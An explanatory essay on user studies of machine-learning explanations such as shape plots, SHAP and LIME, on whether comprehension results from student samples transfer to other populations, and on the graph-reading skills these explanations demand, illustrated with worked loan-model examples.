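# Does understanding of a model's explanation in one group of people hold for another? Populations, graph literacy and the limits of interpretability user studies

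## What does a user study of an explanation measure?

A machine-learning model takes a set of inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, existing debt and years in the current job, and return a probability that the applicant will repay. Many models have too many interacting parts for anyone to follow a prediction from start to finish. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability, try to solve this problem by building models simple enough to inspect or by producing a separate explanation of what a complicated model did. A user study is an experiment in which people see such an explanation and then use it to answer questions or make decisions.

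Such experiments are scarce. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database, of which 128, or 0.7%, included a test of the method on people. They searched only for words in titles and abstracts, so they probably missed some of these tests, but even if there were ten times as many, the share would be only 7%.

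### The explanations people see

The generalized additive model, or GAM, belongs to the inspectable sort. Its prediction is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, which Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, write as

f(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn).

A shape plot is the graph of one of these functions. The horizontal axis shows the feature's value, and the height of the curve shows how much that value adds to or subtracts from the prediction. In an invented example, a lender's GAM produces a credit score, and for one applicant the income curve is at +12, the debt curve at −20 and the job curve at +3. Together, the three features lower her score by 5 points. The only other term in the sum is a constant starting value, so a reader who has all the shape plots has the whole model apart from that constant. The curves can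 be smooth or stepped, depending on the algorithm that fitted them. When the model predicts a yes or a no, the vertical axis usually shows log-odds, a unit few people encounter elsewhere.

A partial dependence plot looks much the same but works for any model. Software sets one feature to a chosen value v in every row of the data, leaves the other features alone, and averages the model's predictions. With N rows, the height of the line at v is

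(1/N) × [f(v, rest of row 1) + ... + f(v, rest of row N)].

For a GAM, this averaging gives the shape plot again, shifted up or down. For other models, it can hide differences between applicants. If a longer loan term raises the prediction for half of the applicants and lowers it equally for the other half, the averaged line is flat. Drawing one line per applicant (an individual conditional expectation plot) shows the difference. A plot of one applicant's line alone is called a ceteris-paribus profile. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared this display with five others in a large experiment with a loan-approval model.

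Feature attribution gives each feature a share of a single prediction. The best-known method, SHAP, starts from the model's average prediction and assigns each feature a positive or negative amount, so that the average and the amounts add up to the prediction for this applicant. If the average is 0.60 and income contributes −0.20, debt −0.10 and job +0.05, the applicant's prediction is 0.35. SHAP's software can draw these amounts as a waterfall plot or a force plot, which *AcME* (2021) shows side by side. A waterfall plot has one row and one arrow per feature, ordered by size, while a force plot puts all the arrows on a single row, with the positive ones on one side and the negative ones on the other. LIME, the other common method, makes slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, records the model's prediction for each and fits a simple linear model to the results. It shows the linear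 model's weights as horizontal bars to the left and right of a centre line.

Some explanations need no chart. A counterfactual statement describes a change in the input that would have changed the output, such as "the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed 4,000 less." Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of user studies up to 2022, describes the typical reader as a declined applicant who wants to know how to get approved. A small decision tree is a series of yes/no questions (is income above 30,000?) that ends in a prediction. The tree may be the model itself, or researchers may train it to imitate a more complex model, in which case even someone who reads the tree perfectly understands only an approximation of that model.

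Shape plots, partial dependence plots and whole trees are global explanations because they describe the model's general behaviour. Attributions and counterfactuals are local because they explain one decision.

### Testing comprehension

Comprehension here means correctly answering questions on what an explanation conveys about the model. It differs from the feeling of having understood. Researchers test it in several ways, which require rather different amounts of work.

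The least demanding task is reading a value, such as how much an income of 40,000 adds to the score. A person can get this right without grasping that the curve describes a model. Naming a feature's direction or importance takes a little more understanding. Kaufman and colleagues showed each participant seven loan scenarios and asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which features pushed the model towards its answer. The difficulty of such questions depends on what the display states explicitly. The study tested six displays with 438 participants. Mean comprehension scores were 41.2 for LIME and 39.7 for the SHAP waterfall plot, which both show each feature's contribution directly, but 23.9 for ceteris-paribus profiles, where the reader has to infer it from how much a line rises or falls.

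In forward simulation, the most common measure in Ma's survey, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. With three shape plots, the person reads a height from each, adds the heights and compares the total with a threshold. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, scored forward simulation as |m − u|, where m is the model's prediction and u is the participant's guess at it. Forward simulation suits global explanations better than local ones. A waterfall plot shows the prediction for its own case, so the researcher has to ask about a new case, which the plot only partly helps the participant predict.

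In counterfactual simulation, participants work backward, identifying which change to the input would alter the output. In one of Kruschel and colleagues' sample questions, the input is 26 and participants must find the new input that gives an output of 10, changing the input as much as possible. That last condition is needed because several inputs can give the same output when the curve is wavy.

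Other tests check whether people recognize what an explanation doesn't tell them. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) includes questions that the explanation gives no basis for answering, and offers "cannot infer" as an option alongside true and false. It reports that participants chose "cannot infer" an average of 1.9 times in eight questions. A study without such questions cannot distinguish a careful reader from one who reads too much into the chart. A participant who can read every value on a shape plot may also still fail to add the curves up, so "comprehension" in a paper's abstract means little until the reader knows which of these abilities the study tested.

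### Satisfaction, trust, effort and good decisions

Many studies ask people how well they understood an explanation instead of testing them, but self-ratings are only loosely related to test scores. Kaufman and colleagues collected both and found a correlation of 0.33, so self-rated understanding accounted for about a tenth of the variation in test scores. Chromik and colleagues had already described an illusion of understanding among lay readers of explanations in 2021. Some researchers measure the two separately. *Conversational Explanations* (2025), for example, had participants pick the most accurate of three models and used a separate questionnaire for self-rated comprehension, acceptance and trust.

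Satisfaction ratings are even further from measuring understanding. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recruited 189 paid participants through Prolific and had them choose the best age to start drawing US Social Security payments in a series of invented cases. One third practised without explanations. Another third got informative explanations, such as that a person will live long, so filing later brings larger monthly payments. The rest got empty ones, such as that filing at 70 pays most because it pays most in the long run. In a later test without help, the informative group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average and the empty group by 3.05. Yet the two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have distinguished the useful explanations from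 the empty ones. The benefit of informative explanations over none was less certain. The group without explanations missed by 2.87 years, and its difference from the informative group was significant for the bonus money participants earned but not for the error itself. The test also measured what people had learned about pensions, not how well they read a model's explanation.

Part of the reason may be what makes people satisfied with an explanation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), with about 200 respondents, found that the best predictors of satisfaction were whether the suggested change seemed feasible and whether people trusted it. A reader can judge both correctly and still misunderstand the model.

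In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, participants who understood the loan model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), largely because they were more likely to notice that it favoured men. The relation might well be different with a fair model. A designer who took trust as a sign of understanding would have chosen ceteris-paribus profiles, which earned the highest trust of the six displays but nearly the lowest comprehension. Ma also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is whether people take the model's advice.

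Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands, and researchers often measure it by asking people to rate that effort. Kruschel and colleagues had 57 people rate shape plots on a nine-point scale and found that the number of peaks and troughs in a curve explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. This is strong evidence about how hard the plots feel, but it doesn't show whether people understand them, since a person can correctly read a jagged curve they find tiring or mistake the units of a smooth one they find easy.

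Understanding a model better does not necessarily help people make better decisions with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in 2018 in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. Every version made the same predictions for the apartments used in these comparisons. People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly best at forward simulation, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output, even though following it more closely would have improved their estimates. When the model badly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected it less than those who could not. This gap nearly disappeared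 in a later experiment in which a note told participants that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the formula had taken up attention people needed for the apartment itself.

Measures other than comprehension matter too. A hospital, for example, may care mostly about whether its doctors make good decisions. But each measure needs its own evidence. A review of the field, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), cites a survey by Rong and colleagues which reports that user study results are often inconsistent across trust, usability, understanding and task performance.

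### Three levels of evaluation

The studies above also differ in how closely they resemble real use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted evaluations into three levels that researchers still use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the explanation in front of them, and the researcher counts the errors they catch. This tests the system in its intended use, but it is slow and expensive. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task that is meant to keep the essence of the real one. Examples include forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and asking people which of two explanations is better. Participants are easy to find and cost little, and the researcher can control the conditions. Functionally-grounded evaluation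 involves no people. The researcher chooses a measurable property as a proxy, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a model, and shows that a new method scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the kind of model in question, so the support for a claim at this level depends on who took part in those experiments.

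They left open whether results at one level predict results at another. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this for the first two levels. In the proxy task, an artificial stand-in for the real decision, 183 online workers looked at photographs of meals and predicted whether an AI would judge the fat content to be above a given percentage. In the decision task, another 102 workers judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and an explanation. The explanation was either a set of similar meals or a list of ingredients the AI had recognised.

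On the proxy task, 62% of participants preferred the similar meals, while 63% preferred the ingredient lists when making the real decision. Accuracy on the proxy task was 64% with either explanation, so a researcher judging by that measure would have called them equally good. But when people made the decision themselves and the AI was wrong, they got 63% of answers right with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it and accept the advice. The evidence is limited to two explanation styles and one topic, though a repeat of both experiments gave the same main results.

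### From participants to people

Each of these studies tested a particular group of people. Suppose a lender wants to attach a waterfall plot to its refusals and asks a university group to test it. The eighty students who answer questions about the plot are the sample. The study population is everyone the group could have recruited, perhaps the 3,000 students on a mailing list. The target population is the people the conclusion is about, here the lender's applicants. Some of them left school at sixteen, and some will open the plot on a phone an hour after being turned down.

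A confidence interval describes the uncertainty in generalizing from the eighty students tested to all 3,000, and strictly only if the group picked the eighty at random. No calculation from the students' answers alone can show whether the result holds for applicants. Testing eight hundred students would make the estimate more precise, but only for students.

Suh and colleagues found that in many of the 128 papers that had tested people, the participants were college students, while the intended users were pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. Thirteen of the papers did not report how many people took part, and many did not report their participants' education or expertise, so readers cannot describe the study population.

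Suppose 85% of the eighty students correctly name the feature that did most to lower the prediction. It is then fair to say that, on that question, the participants understood the plot. Papers often extend this claim to applicants and everyone else simply by writing "users" where the results section had "participants". If reading a waterfall plot takes no knowledge or skill that students have and applicants lack, the students' answers are good evidence about applicants. If it takes practice with negative bars and probabilities, the students may have done well more because of a first-year statistics course than because of the plot.

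## When does a result hold for people who were not tested?

A university group that has tested a lender's explanations on students could make three kinds of claim about the lender's applicants. The first is about the level of comprehension, for example that 85% of applicants will read an explanation correctly. The second is a ranking, for example that applicants will understand one explanation better than another. The third is about a mechanism, for example that a plot helps people who read graphs well because it shows them the whole curve at once. The same experiment can be good evidence for one of these claims and poor evidence for another.

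### Levels, rankings and mechanisms

A group's score depends on everything that makes the questions easier or harder for its members, including schooling, effort, experience with loans and practice at taking tests. If applicants have less recent practice at tests than students, they will score below 85% even if the explanation works the same way for them.

A ranking of explanations can hold despite such differences. A randomised experiment assigns explanations to people by chance, so the groups differ only by luck and in what they saw. If being a student adds ten points to everyone's score, both averages rise by ten and the gap between them stays the same. For example, the comprehension scores in Kaufman and colleagues' loan experiment could poorly predict the scores of a bank's customers and still correctly indicate that those customers would understand LIME better than ceteris-paribus profiles.

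The political scientists Druckman and Kam (2009) make this distinction in *Students as Experimental Participants*, a defence of experiments on students. They accept that students are the wrong people to study when estimating how common an attitude is in the population, but defend using them to study effects, meaning the difference a treatment makes.

A ranking of two explanations fails to transfer from students to applicants when the groups differ in a way that matters more for one explanation than for the other. A claim about a mechanism can still hold, because it includes the conditions under which it applies. For example, "Plots help people who read graphs well" can be true of both students and the public, even if most of the public reads graphs badly.

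It is harder, though, to establish why one explanation works better than another. Suppose students understand a model better from a plot than from a written explanation. They may have done better with the plot because they read graphs well, or because the text was long and they skimmed it. If the first reason is right, the plot should lose its advantage among people who read graphs badly, and if the second is right, it should keep its advantage among anyone who skims. The average scores for the plot and the text are consistent with both reasons. To separate them, the researcher has to measure how well the participants read graphs, or test a shorter text.

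### Moderators

A moderator is a characteristic that changes the size or direction of an explanation's effect. Graph literacy, the ability to extract and use information from common graphs, is a moderator if strong graph readers understand the plot better than the text and weak ones understand the text better. If strong graph readers score 20 points higher than weak ones with both formats, graph literacy affects comprehension but does not moderate the difference between the formats.

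Druckman and Kam used a simulation to show why this matters for student samples. They simulated an experiment in which a persuasive message changes people's opinion of a policy, using three artificial samples of 200 people. The samples differed in how settled people's opinions were, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the "student" sample, 90% of people were at 0 and 10% at 1. In a sample of political convention-goers, 10% were at 0 and 90% at 1. In a random sample of the public, people clustered around 0.5.

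When the message had the same 4-point effect on everyone, the average estimate over 1,000 runs was correct in all three samples. Druckman and Kam then varied the effect from 5 points for people with wholly unsettled opinions to zero for people with wholly settled ones. The average effect was then 4.5 points among the students, 2.5 in the random sample and 0.5 among the convention-goers. A researcher who applied the students' average to the public would have overstated the effect by 80%.

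In the last step, Druckman and Kam estimated the effect separately for different values of the moderator. All three samples then gave the right pattern on average, including the student sample, in which only 20 people had settled opinions. So a lopsided sample can still be useful if the researcher has measured the moderator and it varies among the participants. Druckman and Kam add that when it varies very little, the estimate is still right on average but too uncertain to be much use. Their simulation assumed that the effect falls in a straight line between 0 and 1. The student sample has nobody in the middle of the scale, so it could not have revealed a curve.

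### Reweighting a result

If a researcher knows how each group responds and how common each group is in the target population, simple arithmetic gives the average for that population:

target average = sum, over groups z, of (the sample's average within z) × (z's share of the target population).

In an invented example, a researcher compares a shape plot with a text that contains the same information. Weak graph readers answer 40% of questions correctly with the plot and 60% with the text. Strong graph readers answer 90% correctly with the plot and 75% with the text. The participants are students, and 90% of them are strong graph readers, compared with 45% of the public.

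| | Weak readers | Strong readers | Student sample | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape plot | 40% | 90% | 85% | 62.5% |
| Text | 60% | 75% | 73.5% | 66.75% |
| Plot's advantage, in points | −20 | +15 | +11.5 | −4.25 |

With the plot, students score 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85%, and the public scores 0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 40 = 62.5%. With the text, they score 73.5% and 66.75%. Students therefore score higher with the plot and the public scores higher with the text, even though strong readers respond the same way in both populations, as do weak readers.

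From students to the public, the plot's score falls by 22.5 points and the text's by less than 7, which reverses their ranking. In both populations, strong readers do better with the plot and weak readers with the text, because the example assumes so. With these numbers, the two formats tie when about 57% of people are strong readers. A researcher who wanted only the ranking would therefore need to know whether more or less than 57% of the public are strong readers, but not the exact share.

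The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this arithmetic is justified. They call the problem transportability, the question of when researchers may carry a causal result from the population they experimented on to one that they can only observe. In their opening example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles, estimate the effect for each age group and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. Their formula is

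P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over z.

The star marks New York, z is the age group, and do(x) means that an experimenter assigned the treatment x rather than people choosing it themselves. For the explanations, x is the format, y is a correct answer and z is graph literacy.

Demographers have used this kind of calculation for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim study why its result should be believed. The calculation requires two assumptions.

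One assumption is that people with the same z respond alike in both populations, so that students who read graphs badly are a good guide to members of the public who read graphs badly. This may be wrong, because the students probably read long paragraphs regularly for their studies and the others may not. If members of the public who read graphs badly scored only 45% with the text, instead of the students' 60%, the text's average in the public would be 58.5%. That is below the plot's average, so the reversal in the table would disappear.

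The other assumption is that every z in the target population also occurs in the sample. If no weak readers took part, the formula has no weak readers' scores to reweight.

### When a whole group is missing

Suppose the researcher gave the students a short graph-reading quiz before the experiment and sent home everyone who failed. Researchers often have good reasons for screening, such as removing people who click at random, but here it removes all the weak graph readers. The remaining participants score 90% with the plot and 75% with the text, and the paper reports a 15-point advantage for the plot.

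Strong readers make up 45% of the public and contribute 0.45 × 15 = 6.75 points to the plot's advantage over the text among the public. The other 55%, the weak readers, could contribute anything from −55 points, if they all got everything right with the text and everything wrong with the plot, to +55 points, if the reverse were true. The data from this experiment are therefore compatible with any advantage among the public from 6.75 − 55 = −48.25 points to 6.75 + 55 = +61.75 points.

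Weak readers are unlikely to be at either extreme, so some modest assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose each question has four options, weak readers score at least the 25% expected from guessing, and they do no better than strong readers with either format. Their score then lies between 25% and 90% with the plot and between 25% and 75% with the text. The plot's advantage among the public lies between about −21 and +43 points. This range is much narrower, but we still can't tell which format is better.

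Testing more strong readers would not narrow the range, because it comes from the missing people and not from chance.

The researcher can still work out when the ranking would hold for the public. The plot does better than the text unless weak readers score more than 6.75 / 0.55, or about 12 points, higher with the text. People can debate whether the gap is that large, and a small study of weak readers could test it. Without that study, the paper supports a conclusion only about people who pass the quiz.

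### Which characteristic to reweight on

Researchers seldom have a graph-literacy score for everyone in the target population. Education, which is available from a census along with age and sex, can be a misleading substitute. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with a version of their Los Angeles example in which researchers have a measure of language skill but no record of age. Language skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be much older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same level, so they may respond differently.

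The same thing can happen with education and graph literacy. Suppose the scores are the same as in the table and 40% of the public has a degree. If 67.5% of graduates and 30% of everyone else are strong graph readers, the overall share is again 45%. This time the researcher recruits online, and the people who sign up are unusually good with graphs, so 90% of graduates in the sample and 80% of the others are strong readers.

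The plot's advantage in this sample is 11.5 points among graduates and 8 points among non-graduates. Weighting these figures by the public's shares of graduates and non-graduates gives an advantage of 0.4 × 11.5 + 0.6 × 8 = 9.4 points. The true figure is −4.25. Reweighting by education still gets the ranking wrong because the non-graduates who signed up were not much like non-graduates in general.

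Reweighting can make a correct result wrong. In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, the two cities might have the same mix of ages, but New Yorkers might acquire their language skills earlier. The effect would then be the same in both cities, and the Los Angeles result should not be reweighted. If nobody measured age, researchers can't tell from the data whether the cities differ in age or only in how early people learn, so they have to decide from what they know about the cities.

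Reweighting is also harder when the explanation itself affects the characteristic used to group participants. Suppose a researcher groups participants by how long they looked at the explanation. People may look at a confusing plot for longer than a clear text, so viewing time depends partly on the format. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss the medical version of this problem, in which a treatment changes a biological marker that in turn affects a disease. The weights then have to reflect how the marker would be distributed in the target population after treatment. For explanations, the researcher would need to know how long the public would look at the plot and how long at the text, which they could hardly know without running the study on the public. A graph-reading test given before the experiment avoids this problem.

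Pearl and Bareinboim use selection diagrams to make such judgements explicit. A selection diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects, and a square marks every place where the two populations might differ. If the only square points at graph literacy, students and the public may differ only in the share of people who read graphs well, so reweighting on graph literacy is justified. If a square points directly at the answers, people might respond differently even at the same level of graph literacy, so reweighting on it is not enough. If there are squares everywhere, nothing transfers. The diagram can't prove that a square is absent, but researchers who draw one have to state their assumptions, which others can then challenge.

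### People, treatments, outcomes and contexts

So far only the people have changed, but external validity, the degree to which a result holds beyond the study that produced it, also covers other changes to a study. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley asked in 1963 which populations, settings, treatments and measurements an effect extends to. Lee Cronbach later made a similar division into units, treatments, observations and settings. The four parts are now called people, treatments, outcomes and contexts.

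In a user study, the treatment is the explanation, and a result for a shape plot with three smooth curves may not hold for a plot with twelve jagged curves. The outcome is whatever the researcher measured, and a format that helps people read off a value may not help them decide whether to contest a refusal. The context covers the place, the time and people's reasons for looking at the explanation.

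Context can matter more than who takes part. Druckman and Kam give an example from research on political messages. Many experiments had found that people's opinions move towards whatever message they have just seen, but the effects were much weaker when Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson let participants choose whether to see the message, as people can at home. Participants in a typical user study are also a captive audience, because a researcher pays them to look at an explanation and then asks them about it, whereas an applicant who has just been refused a loan can close the page.

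Timing can also hide an effect. Druckman surveyed people about a proposed casino during a public debate about it. Among attentive people, those who read about the casino's economic benefits held much the same opinions as those who read nothing, probably because both groups had already seen the argument in the news. Similarly, a tutorial on reading waterfall plots might help people who have never seen such a plot but not people who see them every week, so an experiment with only practised readers would make the tutorial look useless.

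Reweighting can adjust for a feature of the context only if that feature varies within the study. If a third of the participants used phones, a researcher can estimate results for phones and laptops separately and combine them in the proportions found among applicants. If everyone used a laptop, there are no results for phone users to reweight, just as there were none for weak readers after the screening test. Reweighting usually can't adjust for the effect of a captive audience either, because every participant is usually part of one.

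### Who has to make the case?

Researchers disagree about what to assume when nobody has tested whether a result holds in another group. Druckman and Kam think the burden of proof should lie with the critic. In their view, a critic who objects that the participants were only students should name a characteristic on which students differ from the target population and explain why it would change the effect. If nobody can do so, they think it is reasonable to expect the effect to hold elsewhere.

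There is a good argument for this default. Any two groups of people differ in countless ways, so a critic who only had to point to a difference could reject every experiment. Even a perfect random sample of this year's public is not a sample of next year's. Pearl and Bareinboim observe that if the new setting could differ from the old one in any way, no result would transfer and science would come to a standstill.

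Druckman and Kam also used a 2006 American survey to compare adults enrolled in college with the general population on a range of characteristics that matter in politics. The two groups were statistically indistinguishable on party loyalty, ideology, social trust and overall media use, among other characteristics. They differed in political knowledge, church attendance and which media they used. The comparison is useful to political scientists, but it provides little evidence about explanations of machine-learning models. For that, we would need to know whether students and the public read graphs equally well, and the comparison did not include graph literacy.

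The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that a trial's estimate applies only to the people in the trial. In their view, anyone who extends it to other people, even to the rest of the population the participants came from, must justify doing so. The justification has to come from other knowledge about why the treatment worked and whether the same reasons apply elsewhere. They think that demanding external validity from a trial expects too much of it and undervalues what it can contribute.

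The economist List (2020) also gives authors the job of helping readers judge external validity. His *Non est Disputandum de Generalizability*, written as a fictional courtroom trial, ends with a set of topics that every study should report on for this purpose. More recently, he has argued for narrowing the gap from the start by studying people as they go about their lives, in a June 2026 *Nature* article discussed in Conversable Economist's *The Generalizability Problem* (2026). For the lender, that would mean testing explanations on applicants who have actually been refused.

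The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Druckman and Kam want researchers to think about moderators and measure them, and they admit that it is not rare for an unnoticed moderator to distort a result from student samples. Deaton and Cartwright would presumably accept a well-argued case for transfer. The camps disagree about what to believe when no one has made a case for or against transfer.

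Pearl and Bareinboim start more cautiously. They treat every characteristic as a possible moderator until the researcher gives a reason to rule it out, although they note that further assumptions, such as effects that add up, would justify more transfers. They also think researchers have a bad habit of listing "threats" to validity at the end of a paper, which is easy and looks prudent. Stating the assumptions under which a result would carry over is riskier, because critics can attack a clear assumption. But readers learn almost nothing about whether a result holds for applicants from the admission that "our participants were students". It would be more informative to state an assumption that someone could test, such as "We assume that weak graph readers in the public respond like the weak graph readers in our sample."

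Druckman and Kam's general argument for assuming transfer is weaker when applied to explanations. It covers effects, so it supports a claim that the plot beat the text but not a claim that 85% of users understand the plot. It also relies on nobody having found a relevant moderator, but Suh and colleagues found so few user studies that this may mainly reflect a lack of research in the field. And when the explanation is a graph, a critic can easily meet Druckman and Kam's demand by pointing out that graph literacy should help people more with a plot than with a text. That doesn't show that the ranking reverses in the public, but it is enough to put the burden of proof back on the researcher.

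Screening out people with weak graph literacy makes the critic's position even harder. A critic who suspects that graph literacy matters would normally look at how those people did, but the study then has no results for them. A rule that trusts the result until someone produces contrary evidence would therefore favour a study that excluded the people who could have provided it.

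## Which skills does reading a model's explanation take?

Graph literacy is one reason students' results might not hold for the public. Reading a graph takes several skills, and explanation plots also require knowledge about models that has little to do with graphs. A person may read graphs well but know little about models, or the reverse. What a plot requires affects who will misread it and whether a short graph quiz would identify those people beforehand.

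### Three levels of graph reading

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of graph comprehension. In *Making Sense of Graphs*, Friel, Curcio and Bright (2001) drew these levels from earlier studies. Reading the data means picking out a value that the graph shows directly, such as the height of a debt curve at 10,000. Reading between the data means comparing or combining values, for example to find where the curve falls fastest. Reading beyond the data means using the graph to infer something it doesn't show directly, such as what the model will predict for a new applicant.

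The levels describe questions, so the same person can answer a question at one level and fail one at the next. Friel and colleagues argue that comprehension also depends on the graph's purpose, the task, the subject area and the reader.

Some people don't reach even the lowest level. In *The different effects of thinking aloud and writing on graph comprehension*, Ali and Peebles (2011) gave 65 first-year psychology students six graphs of invented data, such as the weight of chicks on two diets and two hormone supplements. Some students saw bar graphs and others saw line graphs. Much of the difficulty was keeping track of two causes at once, one on the horizontal axis and one in a colour legend. Ali and Peebles classed anyone who misinterpreted at least three of the six graphs as "pre-elementary".

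Among students who thought aloud, 60% of those with line graphs were pre-elementary, compared with 7% of those with bar graphs. Among students who wrote down their interpretations, the figures were 15% and 19%. The groups had only 14 to 20 members, so the 60% is nine people, but an earlier think-aloud experiment by the same researchers found a similar gap, with 39% for line graphs and none for bar graphs. Talking may have taken up attention that students needed for the graph, or writing may have made them check their ideas. Either way, students did much worse on the same line graphs when they had to talk, so a "graph reading" score partly reflects how the researcher asked for interpretations.

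When students misread the line graphs, they usually ignored the horizontal axis. They matched the two coloured lines to the legend and went no further. A shape plot with a single curve has no legend to distract people, so the risk is greater when a plot has several labelled lines, such as one for homeowners and one for tenants.

### Perception and prior knowledge

The psychologists Priti Shah, Eric Freedman and others explain graph reading as a combination of bottom-up and top-down processing. In bottom-up processing, people start from the picture, group marks into patterns, such as a rising line, and connect the patterns to the variables on the axes, usually going back and forth several times. Top-down processing starts from what people already know, including what they know about the graph's subject, how graphs work and what might explain the pattern they see. Braithwaite and Goldstone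 observe that the main models of graph comprehension differ in many respects, but all include encoding the visual pattern and interpreting it.

The bottom-up part depends on the type of chart. Peebles and Ali (2015) explain in *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* that a line joins separate points into one object, so people tend to take in its slope, while separate bars draw attention to their heights. This is awkward for shape plots, because a feature's contribution to a prediction is the height of the curve at one point, but a curve's most noticeable feature is whether it rises or falls. Practice doesn't necessarily help. Braithwaite and Goldstone cite work by Maichle from 1994, in which skilled graph readers looked at trends spontaneously and needed more effort to recover single values.

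Prior knowledge can change what people take from a graph. Shah and Freedman divided students into those with high and low graph skills and asked them to describe bar and line graphs. According to Peebles and Ali, the skilled students were more likely to report a variable's overall effect from bars than from lines, but only if they knew the subject. Attitudes can also matter. *Experimental Investigation on Top-down and Bottom-up Processing in Graph Comprehension and Decision* reports that newly formed impressions affected how people extracted information from a graph, which one would expect to be the most mechanical stage of reading it.

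Most people already have expectations about loans. An applicant who is sure that a long time in one job counts in her favour might see a wavy curve for job length as rising. Someone with such an expectation can also answer correctly without reading the plot. A study on a familiar topic may therefore overestimate how well its participants read the explanation.

### A loan decision, step by step

Suppose a lender's GAM predicts whether an applicant will repay, using only income and debt. Its contributions are in log-odds. If p is the probability of repayment, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Zero means a 50% probability, and higher values mean a higher probability. The baseline is −1.0, which corresponds to 27%.

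The applicant starts by finding a value on the income plot. She locates her income on the horizontal axis, moves up to the curve and across to the vertical axis, and reads +0.6. She also has to tell height from slope, because the curve might be falling at her income and still be well above zero. Her income would then count in her favor, even though a slightly higher income would lower the prediction.

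To interpret the debt curve's value of −0.9, she needs to read a signed contribution against a baseline. The minus sign means that her debt lowers the prediction compared with a contribution of zero. Software usually shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero, so −0.9 is relative to the average for people in that data. It doesn't mean a 90% reduction or a probability below zero.

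Next she adds the contributions:

−1.0 + 0.6 − 0.9 = −1.3.

A reader of two separate line graphs has to know that the model adds one number from each. The arithmetic is easy, but the graphs don't show that it is needed.

Converting the total to a probability requires her to read log-odds:

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.3) ≈ 0.21, or about 21%.

She now wants to know what would happen if she paid off some of her debt. At the lower amount, the debt curve is at +0.3. She keeps the income contribution at +0.6, which is the skill of holding other features fixed, and adds again:

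−1.0 + 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.1, which gives p ≈ 48%.

Paying off the debt changes her total by the difference between the two heights, 0.3 − (−0.9) = 1.2. She could easily add the new +0.3 to the old total of −1.3 instead. That would give −1.0, or 27%, and she would probably conclude that paying off the debt is hardly worth it. The correct calculation also assumes that her income stays the same. If she takes a second job to pay off the debt, she has to read the income curve again.

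Log-odds are also misleading because the same vertical distance on the plot can represent very different changes in probability. An increase of 1.2 more than doubles this applicant's probability, but it raises the probability of an applicant who starts at 2.0 only from 88% to 96%.

Finally, she has to recognize what she can't learn from the plot. She can't tell whether 48% is enough for a loan, because the lender chooses the threshold. She also can't conclude that paying off debt would make her a more reliable borrower. The curve shows how the model's prediction changes with debt, and people with little debt may repay for other reasons, such as having wealthy parents.

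Reading +0.6 off the income curve takes the lowest of the three levels of skill, and comparing the two heights of the debt curve takes the middle one. Predicting the outcome for a new amount of debt takes the highest, because it goes beyond the data. But someone who is excellent at all three with ordinary graphs could still get stuck at the addition, because it requires knowing a fact about the model.

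### General graph skills and knowledge about models

The table sorts the skills by the displays that need them and by whether experience with ordinary graphs would teach them.

| Skill | Displays that need it | General graph skill or knowledge about models? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a value | Shape plots, partial dependence plots, ceteris-paribus profiles | General |
| Telling height from slope | The same line plots | General |
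| Reading a signed contribution | Shape plots, waterfall and force plots, LIME bars | General for the sign, model knowledge for the baseline |
| Adding contributions | A full set of shape plots; waterfall and force plots, unless the total is printed | Model knowledge |
| Holding other features fixed | All line plots, when the question is about a change | Model knowledge |
| Reading log-odds | Shape plots and attributions for yes/no predictions | Statistical knowledge |
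| Reading an uncertainty band | Any line plot with a band | General for seeing the range, model knowledge for what is uncertain |
| Seeing what the plot doesn't say | All | Mostly model knowledge |

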